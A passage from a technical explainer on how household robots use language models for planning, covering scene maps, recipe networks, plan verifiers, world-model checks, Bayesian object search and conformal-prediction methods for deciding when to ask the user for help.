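| Search, but GPT-4o writes all the steps | 32% / 26% / 36% | 23,600 / 25,000 / 26,900 |

The search tool barely affected success. Thirteen tasks succeeded only with it and ten only without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it cut the number of tokens in large houses by almost three quarters. Without it, the longest single prompt in a large house averaged 62,200 tokens. GPT-4o accepts at most 128,000, so a house with a little over twice as many objects probably wouldn't fit.

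OntoPlan's lead over SayPlan comes mostly from the planning stage. When GPT-4o wrote OntoPlan's steps itself, the average success rate fell to 31%, close to SayPlan's 27%. Many of SayPlan's failures also had little to do with missing knowledge. In 44 tasks, the search ended because the model gave an invalid command, usually one to expand an object instead of a room.

### Real objects, wrong match

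OntoPlan failed in 17 of the 150 tasks, and in 13 of these it matched the user's words to the wrong object or place. For example, it matched "the study" to a bedroom when the user meant a home office. These errors are noise but not hallucinations about the scene, because the bedroom exists. A program that checks only for invented names would miss them, and every plan that OntoPlan returned ran without an error.

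Talking with the user can help when instructions are ambiguous. On ten such instructions, OntoPlan reached the goal eight times when a person answered its questions, but only once when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions. In one of the two failures with a person answering, OntoPlan again made a wrong match. It took "John's room" to be a playroom and failed even after the user corrected it.

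### Asking for something the house doesn't have

Nam and colleagues also gave the systems ten impossible instructions in one of the houses. Seven depended on something missing from the house or from the place the user named, such as a skateboard, a laundry room or a fourth floor. OntoPlan made no plan for any of these seven. For example, it reported that it couldn't find the skateboard and asked whether the skateboard might be somewhere else.

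It questioned two of the other three instructions and misinterpreted the third, "turn on the book", as a request to turn on a lamp. SayPlan and DELTA could not ask questions. SayPlan returned no plan in seven cases and DELTA returned none in eight. In the rest, they returned a wrong or unusable plan.

Some of OntoPlan's replies were still misleading. When the user asked for a laptop from the fourth floor of a three-floor house, it answered, "I couldn't find any laptops on the 4th floor." This implies that the house has a fourth floor, so it is a hallucination by the definition used here, although a harmless one. When the user wanted a briefcase, the system asked about its color and size instead of saying that there was none in the house.

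Ten instructions are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The database also listed everything in the house, so if a search found no skateboard, there was none. Nam and colleagues didn't test the system with cameras or incomplete maps, where a failed search would be weaker evidence that an object is absent.

### A network of actions and their results

Yu Sun's group at the University of South Florida built the *functional object-oriented network*, a store of general knowledge about cooking. Each node represents either a motion or an object in a particular state. A *functional unit* describes one action by linking the objects it needs, the motion and the results. In an example from *Evaluating Recipes Generated from Functional Object-Oriented Network* (Sakib, Baez and colleagues, 2021), slicing links a whole lemon and a knife to a halved lemon. People created the units by hand from cooking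 videos.

To find a plan, a program starts from the goal and works backwards. It finds a unit that produces the goal, checks whether the kitchen contains that unit's inputs, and looks for other units to produce any that are missing. The resulting sequence, called a *task tree*, can combine steps from several videos. The program needs a list of what is in the kitchen, because without one it could use the network to produce the same plan with a dishwasher for either of our kitchens.

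Nine people compared the network's recipes with recipes that other people had written. Sakib and colleagues found no significant difference in quality and concluded that the two were equivalent. Their own equivalence test doesn't support this, since the confidence intervals extend beyond the margins they had set. The network's recipes may be about as good, but nine raters were too few to establish that.

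The network's larger weakness was coverage. By 2023 it held 140 recipes, and adding more took a lot of manual work. Sakib and Sun (2023), in *From Cooking Recipes to Robot Task Trees*, used language models to fill the gaps:

1. ChatGPT wrote a recipe for the dish that the user wanted.
2. A version of GPT-3, trained on 180 examples, converted the recipe into a task tree, five times over.
3. A program removed units with missing parts or with a change of state that never occurs in the network, such as from sliced to whole.
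4. The program merged the remaining units with the network and searched for the plan with the lowest cost, where actions that are harder for the robot cost more.

The researchers checked the plans for 60 recipes by hand. Compared with an earlier method that adapted recipes from the network alone, accuracy was 4% higher for salads, 6% for drinks and 45% for muffins. The network contained ten salads and ten drinks but only one muffin recipe, so the large gain for muffins mainly shows how much a language model can add to a sparse network, not how much the network improves the language model's answers.

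The network did help choose easier actions. For instance, it had separate difficulty scores for pouring and scooping, and the final plan had a lower score than GPT-3's first plan in 40% of cases.

Merging several model-written plans adds mistakes as well as correct alternatives. Suppose GPT-3 gets a particular step wrong 20% of the time, independently in each of the five trees. The chance that at least one tree has the step right is

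1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%,

but the chance that at least one has it wrong is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The result therefore depends on how well the program filters out wrong steps. Sakib and Sun report a gap in their filter. GPT-3 sometimes invented new names for ingredients, states or motions, which the list of valid changes didn't cover.

They also give an example of a problem that general knowledge can't solve. A plan may include putting ice in an empty glass, but the glass on the table could be upside down. The robot would then have to turn it over first, and it can find this out only by looking at the glass.

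### Retrieving similar examples

The third kind of store contains whole tasks with correct plans. *LLM-Planner* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2023) stored 100 examples from ALFRED, a set of household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator. For each new instruction, a program converted the text into a vector, found the nine stored instructions with the closest vectors, and gave them to GPT-3 with their plans. For an instruction to cook a potato, a plan for cooking an egg would probably be more useful than one for cleaning a plate.

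To test the effect of choosing similar examples, the researchers had GPT-3 plan each of the 100 stored tasks using examples from the other 99. A plan counted as correct only if it matched the reference plan exactly. GPT-3 got 40.59% of the plans right with nine similar examples and 17.48% with nine random ones, so the gain came from the examples' relevance, not their number.

This kind of retrieval shows the model what a correct plan looks like and which action names the simulator accepts, but not what is in the room. For the mug instruction, the closest example might well be a plan to load a plate into a dishwasher. That would help in the first kitchen, but in the second it could make the model more likely to assume there is a dishwasher. Kim, Kim and Choi observe in *Multi-Modal Grounded Planning and Efficient Replanning for Learning Embodied Agents* (2025) that even leading planners of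 this kind rely mostly on linguistic common sense.

The next table applies the three kinds of store to the five failures defined earlier:

| Failure | Map of this place | General task knowledge | Past examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| False anywhere | No | Yes, if it covers the action | Sometimes |
| True in general, false here | Yes, if complete and up to date | No | No |
| Outside the robot's vocabulary or skills | Yes, for names of objects | Partly, if it includes the robot's abilities | Yes, if they come from the same robot |
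| Misperceived scene | No, and it may preserve the mistake | No | No |
| Not what the user wants | Only if it records preferences | No | Only if they come from this user |

Each "yes" also holds only if the model uses the information it receives. In Chakraborty and colleagues' work, models often invented objects even though the prompt contained a short, correct list.

### When the map is out of date

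A map that was correct when the robot made it can be wrong a day later. Rana and colleagues assume that objects stay where they were, and Nam and colleagues start every task with a complete and current description, so neither study measures how an outdated map affects a plan.

How quickly an entry becomes unreliable depends on the object. If someone moves the mug on half of all days, there is only a 12.5% chance that nobody has moved it since the robot saw it three days ago:

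0.5³ = 12.5%.

If people move or remove a dishwasher about once in ten years, a month-old entry for it is still right about 99% of the time. The software could therefore rely on an old entry for the dishwasher, but treat the mug's last recorded location as the first place to look. To do this, it has to store the date of each observation.

An outdated entry is hard for a language model to detect. If the owners replaced the dishwasher with drawers last week and the map hasn't been updated, a search for the dishwasher still returns an identifier that exists in the map, and the model uses it as instructed. The plan matches the map, so the mistake shows up only when the robot looks at the counter.

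### When a robot stores its own mistakes

Many systems update the store as the robot works, which keeps it current but can also preserve errors. Qi and colleagues update their graph from the robot's logs whether or not the plan passed its checks. If a log records a drawer as a dishwasher, the error could enter the graph as a fact about the kitchen. Their experiments don't show how often this happens. They also don't isolate the benefit of the graph, because the full system used a newer language model and different prompts than some of the systems it was compared with.

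OntoPlan would have a similar weakness on a real robot. As it plans, it writes the expected result of each completed stage into the database and uses that result to plan the next stage. In the tests, actions always had their expected results. A real robot might drop a mug, and the database would still list the mug as being in the dishwasher until a camera or a person corrected the entry.

Rules that derive new facts can spread such an error. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, the robot records a new key inside a vase, and the database then derives that the key is also in a bedroom, on a particular floor and in the building. If the robot had mistaken something else for a key, all of these facts would be wrong. They are easy to remove, though, because deleting the original entry also deletes the facts derived from it.

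A language model's guesses can also contaminate the store. The software can distinguish a guess, such as the invented dishwasher in the earlier example, from an observation only if it records the source of each entry.

Another option is to store common knowledge separately from knowledge of the robot's own environment. *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction* (Scheibl, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier robot for finding household items that does this. It checks its memories of the environment first and asks a language model where to look only if it has no memory of the item. If such a robot saves the mug's location only after finding the mug, a wrong guess wastes some time but doesn't mislead it the next day.

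## Checking the model's answers before acting

A robot can benefit from an unreliable model if its software rejects wrong answers before the robot acts on them. In the simulated kitchen where 87% of GPT-3's answers were noise, the robot still reached most of its goals because Kirk and colleagues had its software test the answers before using one.

### Many answers and a filter

The STARS system (Search Tree, Analyze and Repair, and Selection) prompts a language model for a goal for each object the robot perceives. The robot's planning software then works out the steps to reach each goal.

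1. The software sends GPT-3 a prompt with the task, the object, its location and some worked examples.
2. A *beam search* follows several likely continuations at once, so GPT-3 returns a range of answers.
3. The software tests whether it can parse each answer, whether everything mentioned matches an object the robot can observe, and whether the robot can do what the goal requires with those objects.
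4. If an answer fails, the software sends it back with the reason, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet." GPT-3 then returns a new range of answers.
5. GPT-4 receives a numbered list of the answers that passed and picks the most reasonable one.
6. If a user is available, the robot asks whether the goal is right. After a "no", it proposes another. If none is right, the user states the goal.

In our second kitchen, "the mug is in the dishwasher" would fail the third step, and after a repair prompt GPT-3 might suggest the sink instead. The sink would suit a user who had said only "Tidy the kitchen".

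The simulated one-armed robot had three tasks: tidying a kitchen with 35 objects, storing 15 groceries and clearing 12 objects from an office desk. The table shows the share of goals it achieved without a user's help.

| Version | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, prompt with examples | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Beam search | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Beam search and selection by GPT-4 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
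| Beam search, testing and repair | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| Full STARS | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |

Collecting more answers did not help by itself. Having GPT-4 choose among untested answers did not help either, probably because it couldn't tell which ones this robot could use. GPT-4 chose well in two of the tasks once the software had removed the answers the robot couldn't use.

The robot could not have acted on over 70% of the answers in the kitchen, 58% of those for the groceries and 85% of those in the office. These answers contained unknown words, objects that the robot couldn't find, sentences it couldn't parse or actions that the objects didn't allow. A perfect filter for these faults would still leave many wrong answers. In the office, it would keep 15 of every 100 answers, and only five of those would match what the user wanted.

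Much of the trouble in the kitchen arose because the robot couldn't tell clean dishes from dirty ones. A mug on the table belonged in the dishwasher or sink, while a mug in the dish rack belonged in the cupboard. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, and gave it two similar hints about bottles and food, the robot achieved 92.5% of the goals.

With a user's help, STARS achieved 100% in all three tasks. The design guarantees this, since the user supplies the goal whenever every suggestion is wrong, and the earlier method also reached 100% with help. The real gain was in the user's effort:

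| Words from the user | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 403 | 92 | 184 |
| STARS | 127 | 44 | 60 |

These totals include the words that set the tasks, 76 in the kitchen. The other 51 words there were yes-or-no answers to 51 questions. That is a lot of questions for 35 objects, and STARS also used about three times as many tokens in the kitchen as the earlier method the first time it did the tasks. But the robot stored the answers, and the second time it completed each task from a two-word instruction without using a language model.

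### Rules that improve with use

Zhu and Simmons check general rules instead of answers about single objects. When their simulated kitchen robot had no rule for a situation, GPT-4 chose an action and wrote an if-then rule to cover similar cases, first in English and then as Python code. For example, if the task is to find an object and its location is known, the robot should go there.

The software first runs the new rule on the situation that prompted it, which exposes code that doesn't work. It uses a second GPT-4 prompt to check the rules for unnecessary conditions. It also checks for loops. For example, a rule to pick up any object in view when the gripper is empty would make the robot pick up a mug it had just put away. If the robot returns to an earlier state, the software prompts GPT-4 for a different action.

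Each rule also has a score, *U*, which the software updates when the robot decides that it has finished a task:

U_new = (N · U_old + 0.95^Δt) / (N + 1),

where *N* is how often the robot has used the rule and *Δt* is the time between using it and finishing. A rule used one step before the end earns 0.95 and one used ten steps before earns 0.60. If several rules apply, the software picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^U. Since *U* lies between 0 and 1, even a perfect rule wins against a useless one only 73% of the time, so a bad rule remains in occasional use unless the review removes it.

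The robot learned 27 rules in one kitchen, then worked in another, where it had to find objects, slice food and clear the countertops. It achieved all 45 goals, 42 of them without further help from GPT-4. The other three involved objects that weren't in the kitchen, which hadn't happened in its training. A second version of the robot asked GPT-4 for every action and achieved 44 goals. In its one failure, it treated "find a mug" as "find a cup" and stopped before searching the sink, where the mug was. It also used an average of 54,754 tokens per search, compared with 917 for the robot with rules, not counting the tokens spent learning them.

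No outside program checks whether the robot has really finished, so a rule that ends tasks too early would get a high score. Inefficient rules can also survive. One of them put each object from the countertop in its own empty cabinet, which took about 7.5 steps per object instead of 5.1.

### Planners and verifiers

Software can check a plan more strictly if somebody has written down exactly what each action requires and what it changes. The usual notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A *domain file* defines the actions, and a *task file* lists the objects, their initial states and the goal. For our robot, the entry for opening the dishwasher would contain this information:

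- precondition: the robot is at the dishwasher, the gripper is empty and the door is closed;
- effect: the door is open.

A *verifier* goes through a finished plan one step at a time and updates the state after each action. It rejects the plan if a precondition is false or if the goal is not true at the end. Here is how it would handle the typical written plan for the mug:

| Step | Are the preconditions true? | New state |
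|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | Yes | The gripper holds the mug |
| Go to the dishwasher | Yes | The robot is at the dishwasher |
| Open the dishwasher | No, the gripper is not empty | Plan rejected |

A *planner* uses the same files to search for a plan itself. It would have the robot open the dishwasher first and then fetch the mug. OntoPlan used a planner for its steps. In the second kitchen, a goal that mentions a dishwasher would fail immediately, because the task file doesn't list one.

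The best-known case for such tools comes from Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models retrieve plans that resemble their training text and don't work out how the steps interact. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. The results were worse still when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects, which makes no difference to a planner.
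2. Language models can't reliably check plans either. On a puzzle about coloring a network so that neighbors differ, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Having it criticize its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognize correct solutions and went on to replace them.
3. A correct verifier never accepts an invalid plan. If a system returns only verified plans, all of them are valid, however poor the model's suggestions are.

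Kambhampati and colleagues propose a loop in which the model suggests a plan, external programs identify its flaws, and the model tries again. Such a system may fail to find a plan, but it won't return an invalid one. They also want models to help write the action rules, provided that people check the rules before a planner uses them.

The first premise is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models, without other tools, on 360 new planning tasks in PDDL, some with hundreds of blocks to stack. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planners solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names.

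The third premise doesn't depend on the first and still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues used a verifier to tell valid plans from invalid ones. A language model may return a plan that only looks right, whereas a conventional planner that runs out of time returns no plan. The mug task is far easier than these, so a current model should seldom get its steps in the wrong order, but checking a plan of six or seven steps takes almost no computation.

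A planner helps some models more than others. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), language models wrote PDDL files for a planner to solve. On a standard set of planning problems, this approach raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini-3-flash reached about 97% with or without it.

### Asking again with the reason for the failure

When a robot's plan fails a check, *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) turns the failed precondition into a new prompt. If the robot can't open a door because it is holding something, the prompt includes that reason, and the language model proposes a corrective action, such as putting the object down.

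Several methods were compared on 100 household tasks in seven VirtualHome scenes, using OpenAI models of the time. People judged whether the plans were correct.

| Method | Executable | Judged correct | Corrections per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into allowed steps, no feedback | 72.5% | 38.2% | None |
| Trying the next-best steps after a failure | 76.4% | 38.9% | 7.7 |
| SayCan with perfect success estimates | 100.0% | 28.9% | None |
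| CAPE, prompt reports only the failure | 97.6% | 41.1% | 1.1 |
| CAPE, prompt gives the reason | 98.3% | 42.6% | 0.7 |
| CAPE, prompt gives the reason, new matching score | 98.6% | 48.5% | 1.3 |

Most of the gain in executability came from telling the model that the step had failed. Explaining why it had failed saved some attempts but raised correctness by only 1.5 percentage points. Chakraborty and colleagues found that specific feedback helped more when the model had invented an object.

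A change in how the software matched the model's words to allowed steps raised correctness by another 5.9 points. The formula from the first VirtualHome experiments adds the similarity *C* to the weighted log probability *P*, so a very high value for one can hide a poor value for the other. The new one multiplies them:

score = (C + 1)/2 · e^P.

A step now needs a reasonable value for both.

Raman and colleagues also tested CAPE on a four-legged Spot robot with one arm, in six tasks and two rooms. CAPE produced correct plans about 76% more often than SayCan. In one case, the feedback helped the robot deal with having only one arm.

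### Valid plans that are still wrong

The SayCan row in the table shows that a plan can be executable and still be wrong. With perfect success estimates, every plan ran, but people judged fewer than a third of them correct. This was the researchers' own version of SayCan, which considered at most 1,500 possible steps at a time, so the figure doesn't describe the original system. A verifier would also accept plans that are executable but wrong, such as the earlier plan to turn on a shower instead of a washing machine.

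A check can also fail because its facts are wrong. If perception software labels the drawers as a dishwasher, the task file will contain a dishwasher, and a plan to open it will pass the check. The same happens if the language model writes the whole task file and adds a dishwasher because the instruction mentions one. The verifier would then be comparing one of the model's guesses with another. It is safer to take the list of objects from the robot's cameras or map and let the model write only the goal.

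The rules can be incomplete as well. A plan to put the hand-painted mug in the dishwasher passes the check unless somebody has added the precondition that a mug must be dishwasher-safe. Engineers can't anticipate every such condition. A language model can suggest many more, but its suggestions will contain noise too.

A strict check can also reject good answers. STARS discards any goal that mentions an object the robot can't observe, so it would reject the earlier plan to dry the mug with the towel in the closed drawer. An engineer could instead have the robot look for an object it hasn't seen yet, or ask the user when it is unsure.

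### Simulated successes

Written rules are little help in predicting whether a gripper will hold a wet mug. Engineers can instead use a *world model*, here a neural network that takes a camera image and a series of robot movements and generates a video of what should happen. Software could reject a movement if the video shows the mug falling, although world models also hallucinate.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models against recordings of real robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each model generated a video from the first image and the recorded movements, and the researchers compared it with what really happened. In most of the recordings, about 40% of the attempts failed. In one example, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed a successful grasp.

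For one of the robots, AgiBot's G2, the best model scored 72.5 out of 100 for correct physical outcomes in the first 30 seconds and 60.3 over whole recordings of about two minutes. The other four models tested on that robot scored between 33 and 42 over whole recordings. All the models reproduced the movement of the arm or hand better than that of the objects. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, for example, scored 89.4 for the position of the G2's arm and 45.4 for the objects. This makes sense because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while the objects' movement depends on contact and friction. The mistakes are harder for a person to notice because the arm in the video moves as it should.

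These scores count errors in both directions, so they don't show how often a model turns a failure into a success. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, measured this directly and called it *optimism bias*. They altered successful movements so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. The bias is the share of these cases in which the model still shows success:

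OB = P(video shows success | the movement would fail).

Across 12 model versions, OB ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%. The least biased version, Wan 2.1, received the altered movements as written instructions, which may have made the failure easier to predict. Versions that received only the motor commands had an OB of at least 51.3%.

A biased model is nearly useless as a check. Suppose 40% of a robot's grasps would miss and the model correctly shows success for 95% of the good ones. If OB is 76.9%, as it was for one version of a model called DreamDojo, a predicted success is right

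0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.769) ≈ 65%

of the time. Without the check, 60% of the grasps would succeed anyway. With an OB of 12.8%, the figure would be 92%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Before further training on such data, the same DreamDojo model completed 14% of normal tasks in its videos and had an OB of 51.3%. Afterwards it completed 92%, but its OB had risen to 76.9%. Including more failures in the training data, as Yang and colleagues suggest, may help but is unlikely to be enough. Duan and colleagues collected training data for the G2 in which about 20% of the attempts were failed or poor, and the models they adapted with it still made many errors about outcomes.

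## Treating answers as guesses and asking for help

A robot can't check every answer before it acts. If it has to fetch a mug that isn't in view, a language model may suggest the cupboard, and the robot can't tell whether the mug is there until it opens the door. The answer is still useful if the robot's software stores it as a probability instead of a fact.

### Looking for the mug

Suppose the model's answer amounts to a 70% chance that the mug is in the cupboard, 20% that it is on the desk in the study and 10% that it is in the sink. The robot opens the cupboard and sees no mug. It would notice a mug there 90% of the time, since one could be behind a bowl. Bayes' rule, used earlier for the dishwasher, gives the new probabilities (each product divided by the total, 0.37):

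| Place | Before | Chance of seeing no mug in the cupboard | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Desk | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Sink | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The robot therefore tries the desk next. Suppose it finds no mug there or in the sink, and would also notice a mug in those places 90% of the time. The probabilities then return to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, because each has shrunk by the same factor, and the robot would search the same three places again. To prevent this, the software needs an entry for "somewhere else". If that entry starts at 5%, it rises to 34% after one unsuccessful round and 84% after two.

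A robot that stores "the mug is in the cupboard" as a fact has in effect given the cupboard a probability of 1 and every other place 0. Looking can't change these values, because

1 × 0.1 / (1 × 0.1 + 0) = 1.

This robot may search the cupboard again or give up, but it has no reason to try the desk. It fails in the 30% of cases where the mug is elsewhere, while the other robot only loses some time. With perfect eyesight, searching in the order of the model's guesses takes 1.4 looks on average, compared with 2 in random order. If the model had swapped the cupboard and the sink, the average would be 2.6.

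### Guesses inside a search program

In Shah, Equi and colleagues' *Navigation with Large Language Models* (2023), a simulated robot had to find an object, such as a bed or a toilet, in an unfamiliar home. The standard method, which uses no language model, is to go to the nearest place on the edge of the explored area. Shah and colleagues polled GPT-3.5 by asking it ten times which group of nearby objects was most likely to lead to the target, and ten times which was least likely. The robot then went to the place with the highest score:

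score = 300 · (share of "most likely" answers) − 150 · (share of "least likely" answers) − distance.

If the poll favors no place in particular, distance decides, as in the standard method.

The robot found the object in 68.9% of attempts with these hints and 61.1% without a language model. An earlier system that simply followed the model's choice succeeded in 54.4% of attempts, which was worse than using no language model. The simulator supplied correct object labels, so perception errors did not affect these results. Shah and colleagues also tested a real robot in a cafeteria and an apartment building, where it ran out of time without a language model.

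*Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (Zhao, Lee and Hsu, 2023) used a language model's guesses in a *tree search*, which simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing one. The model suggested both likely places for objects and promising actions. To turn its answers into probabilities, Zhao and colleagues asked about each object several times and counted how often each place came up. They gave a probability of 0.001 to every place the model never mentioned, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Suppose the model mentions only the cupboard, the desk and the sink, and the house has 20 other places. Once the robot has ruled out those three, the probability for each of the other places rises to 5%.

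In unfamiliar apartments, GPT-3.5 completed 82.9% of simple tasks with tree search and 74.3% when it chose the actions directly, according to Wizwand's page of benchmark results, *Embodied Task Planning on VirtualHome Novel Apartment (Unseen)*. On tasks with three objects in new combinations, it completed 38.8% with tree search and 6.9% without it. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the location guesses and how much from planning ahead.

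A real camera can miss an object that is in front of it. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*. They assume that a robot that has seen a share *v* of a place would have noticed the object, if it were there, with probability 0.99 · *v*. The 90% in the mug example corresponds to seeing about 91% of the cupboard.

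The CoCo-TAMP system uses two kinds of common sense. GPT-4o supplies starting probabilities for which room and surface an object is on or in. The system also assumes that similar objects are usually together, so a glass on the kitchen table makes it more likely that a mug is there too. It uses GPT-4o to decide when to drop this assumption, for example with light switches, which are all over a house.

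For comparison, the researchers ran the same planner without either kind of knowledge, starting with equal probabilities for all places. CoCo-TAMP reduced the total time for planning and acting by an average of 62.7% in simulated homes. The table shows how much longer each version took than the fastest one in homes with six rooms and twelve surfaces, averaged over 50 homes:

| Starting probabilities | Method of updating | Extra time |
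|---|---|---|
| Equal | Bayes' rule | 1,205 seconds |
| From GPT-4o | Bayes' rule | 248 seconds |
| Equal | Bayes' rule and similar objects | 185 seconds |
| From GPT-4o | Bayes' rule and similar objects | 0 (fastest) |
| Equal | GPT-4o | 895 seconds |
| From GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 101 seconds |

The margins of error are wide enough that the differences of 248 and 101 seconds could be due to chance. In the last two rows, GPT-4o also revised the probabilities after each look. Kim and colleagues write that this was slower than using no common sense when the starting probabilities were equal, but in their measurements it was faster in all six layouts.

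The weakness of this approach appeared when the researchers put objects in random places. The versions with Bayes' rule completed the task in all five homes, while those in which GPT-4o did the updating failed in three. Five homes is a very small sample, but the result makes sense, because a model that keeps favoring the places where an apple ought to be can override what the robot has seen. The other simulated homes had objects in sensible places, which favors methods that rely on common sense.

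On a real robot in a mock apartment with three surfaces, the time fell from 365 seconds to 100. Most of the saving came from the assumption about similar objects, which reduced the time to 112 seconds by itself.

A robot can also keep several guesses about what the user wants. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose weighted combinations of target objects, where they should go and where they might be now. After every action, the software deletes the combinations that contradict what the robot sees. If less than about 30% of the total weight remains, it requests new guesses from the model. This gives the robot a way to recover when all of the first guesses were poor.

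### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Searching can't tell a robot which of two mugs the user meant. STARS asked the user to confirm its goals, which took 51 questions in one kitchen. KnowNo, a system from Ren, Dixit and colleagues' *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), asks only when more than one option seems plausible. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for choosing a set of answers that contains the right one at a known rate:

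1. A language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as its confidence in the options.
3. Before this, the researchers collect *N* example tasks and mark the right option in each. The score for a task is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
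4. They sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a target error rate *ε*, the threshold is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
5. In a new task, the software keeps every option for which 1 minus the confidence is at or below the threshold.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

With 99 example tasks and a 10% error target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.85. The software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 15%. If the model gives a blue mug 55% and a white mug 35%, the robot asks which one to put in the dishwasher. If the model gives the blue mug 92%, the robot takes it without asking.

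This works because, if the new task comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to be at any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option passes. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but with a poor model, more options pass and the robot asks more often.

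The 90% is an average over many possible sets of examples. With any one set of 99 tasks, the true rate would typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%, and with 400 tasks, within about 1.5. Ren and colleagues used 400 and made the threshold slightly stricter to be 99% confident of reaching the target. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the step where the model gave the right option its lowest confidence, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

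The guarantee applies only if new tasks resemble the examples. If every example came from a kitchen with a dishwasher, the 90% doesn't apply to a kitchen without one. The right option there may be E, but if the model gives 95% to "open the dishwasher", the robot goes ahead without asking. The guarantee also assumes that the scene description is right, the user answers correctly and the robot's skills work.

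Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests show the effect of the last assumption. With a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their combined confidence passed a limit, needed help in 81% of trials to plan equally well. Without help, the robot completed 51% of the tasks.

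In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had received. With KnowNo, the arm completed 74% of the tasks, close to the 75% target, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials. Without help, it completed 38%. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so many of the questions were necessary.

### Whether the model's confidence carries information

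A model's confidence can be informative in two ways. The options it rates higher may be right more often, which is enough to choose a good search order. Its confidence may also be calibrated, meaning that options it rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time.

A robot can waste time if the model ranks the locations correctly but its probabilities are too extreme. Suppose the model gives the cupboard a probability of 99% when it should be 70%. After one unsuccessful look, the cupboard is still at 91%, and after two it is at about 50%, still ahead of the desk. The robot would look in the cupboard three times before trying anywhere else.

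The way the software obtains the model's confidence affects how often the robot succeeds. When Shah and colleagues replaced their poll with the probabilities that a model assigned to tokens, success fell from 68.9% to 60.4%, about the same as with random scores (61.1%). They argue that token probabilities depend too much on wording, since descriptions of similar places can get very different values. KnowNo and CoCo-TAMP avoid much of this problem by having the model choose a single letter.

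The option letters can also introduce bias. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored options D and E over A and B, whatever they contained. KnowNo still planned correctly 87% of the time with this model, but it asked for help 86% of the time, up from 67%. In CoCo-TAMP, by contrast, GPT-4o's letter probabilities seem to have been informative, because they shortened the search in most layouts. This shows that the model often ranked the right places highly, but not that its percentages were accurate.

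The more recent evidence is also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that models often contain information about which questions they can answer but fail to use it. Today's leading models are better at declining factual questions, but that doesn't establish that guesses they make with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time in a home kitchen. A robot's designers can measure this by recording the model's confidence in a few hundred guesses and comparing it with how often the guesses were right.

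### Counting needless questions

A robot that always asked for help would have an excellent success rate, so success alone is a poor measure. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) measures two kinds of mistake. *Over-asking* is the share of clear instructions for which the robot asks anyway. *Over-stepping* is the share of the robot's confident decisions that are wrong.

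Their method gives the model examples of how to reason about uncertainty. For each of 400 past tasks, a language model receives the correct options and explains why they are correct. When a new instruction arrives, the software retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model writes a similar explanation before it answers. The model can then name the valid options directly, or conformal prediction can select them, as in KnowNo.

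The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household instructions, some with safety problems, such as a request to heat food when one of the bowls is metal. They set a success target of 85% for conformal prediction.

| Method | Right option included | Asked for help | Over-asking | Over-stepping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
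| Introspective planning alone | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

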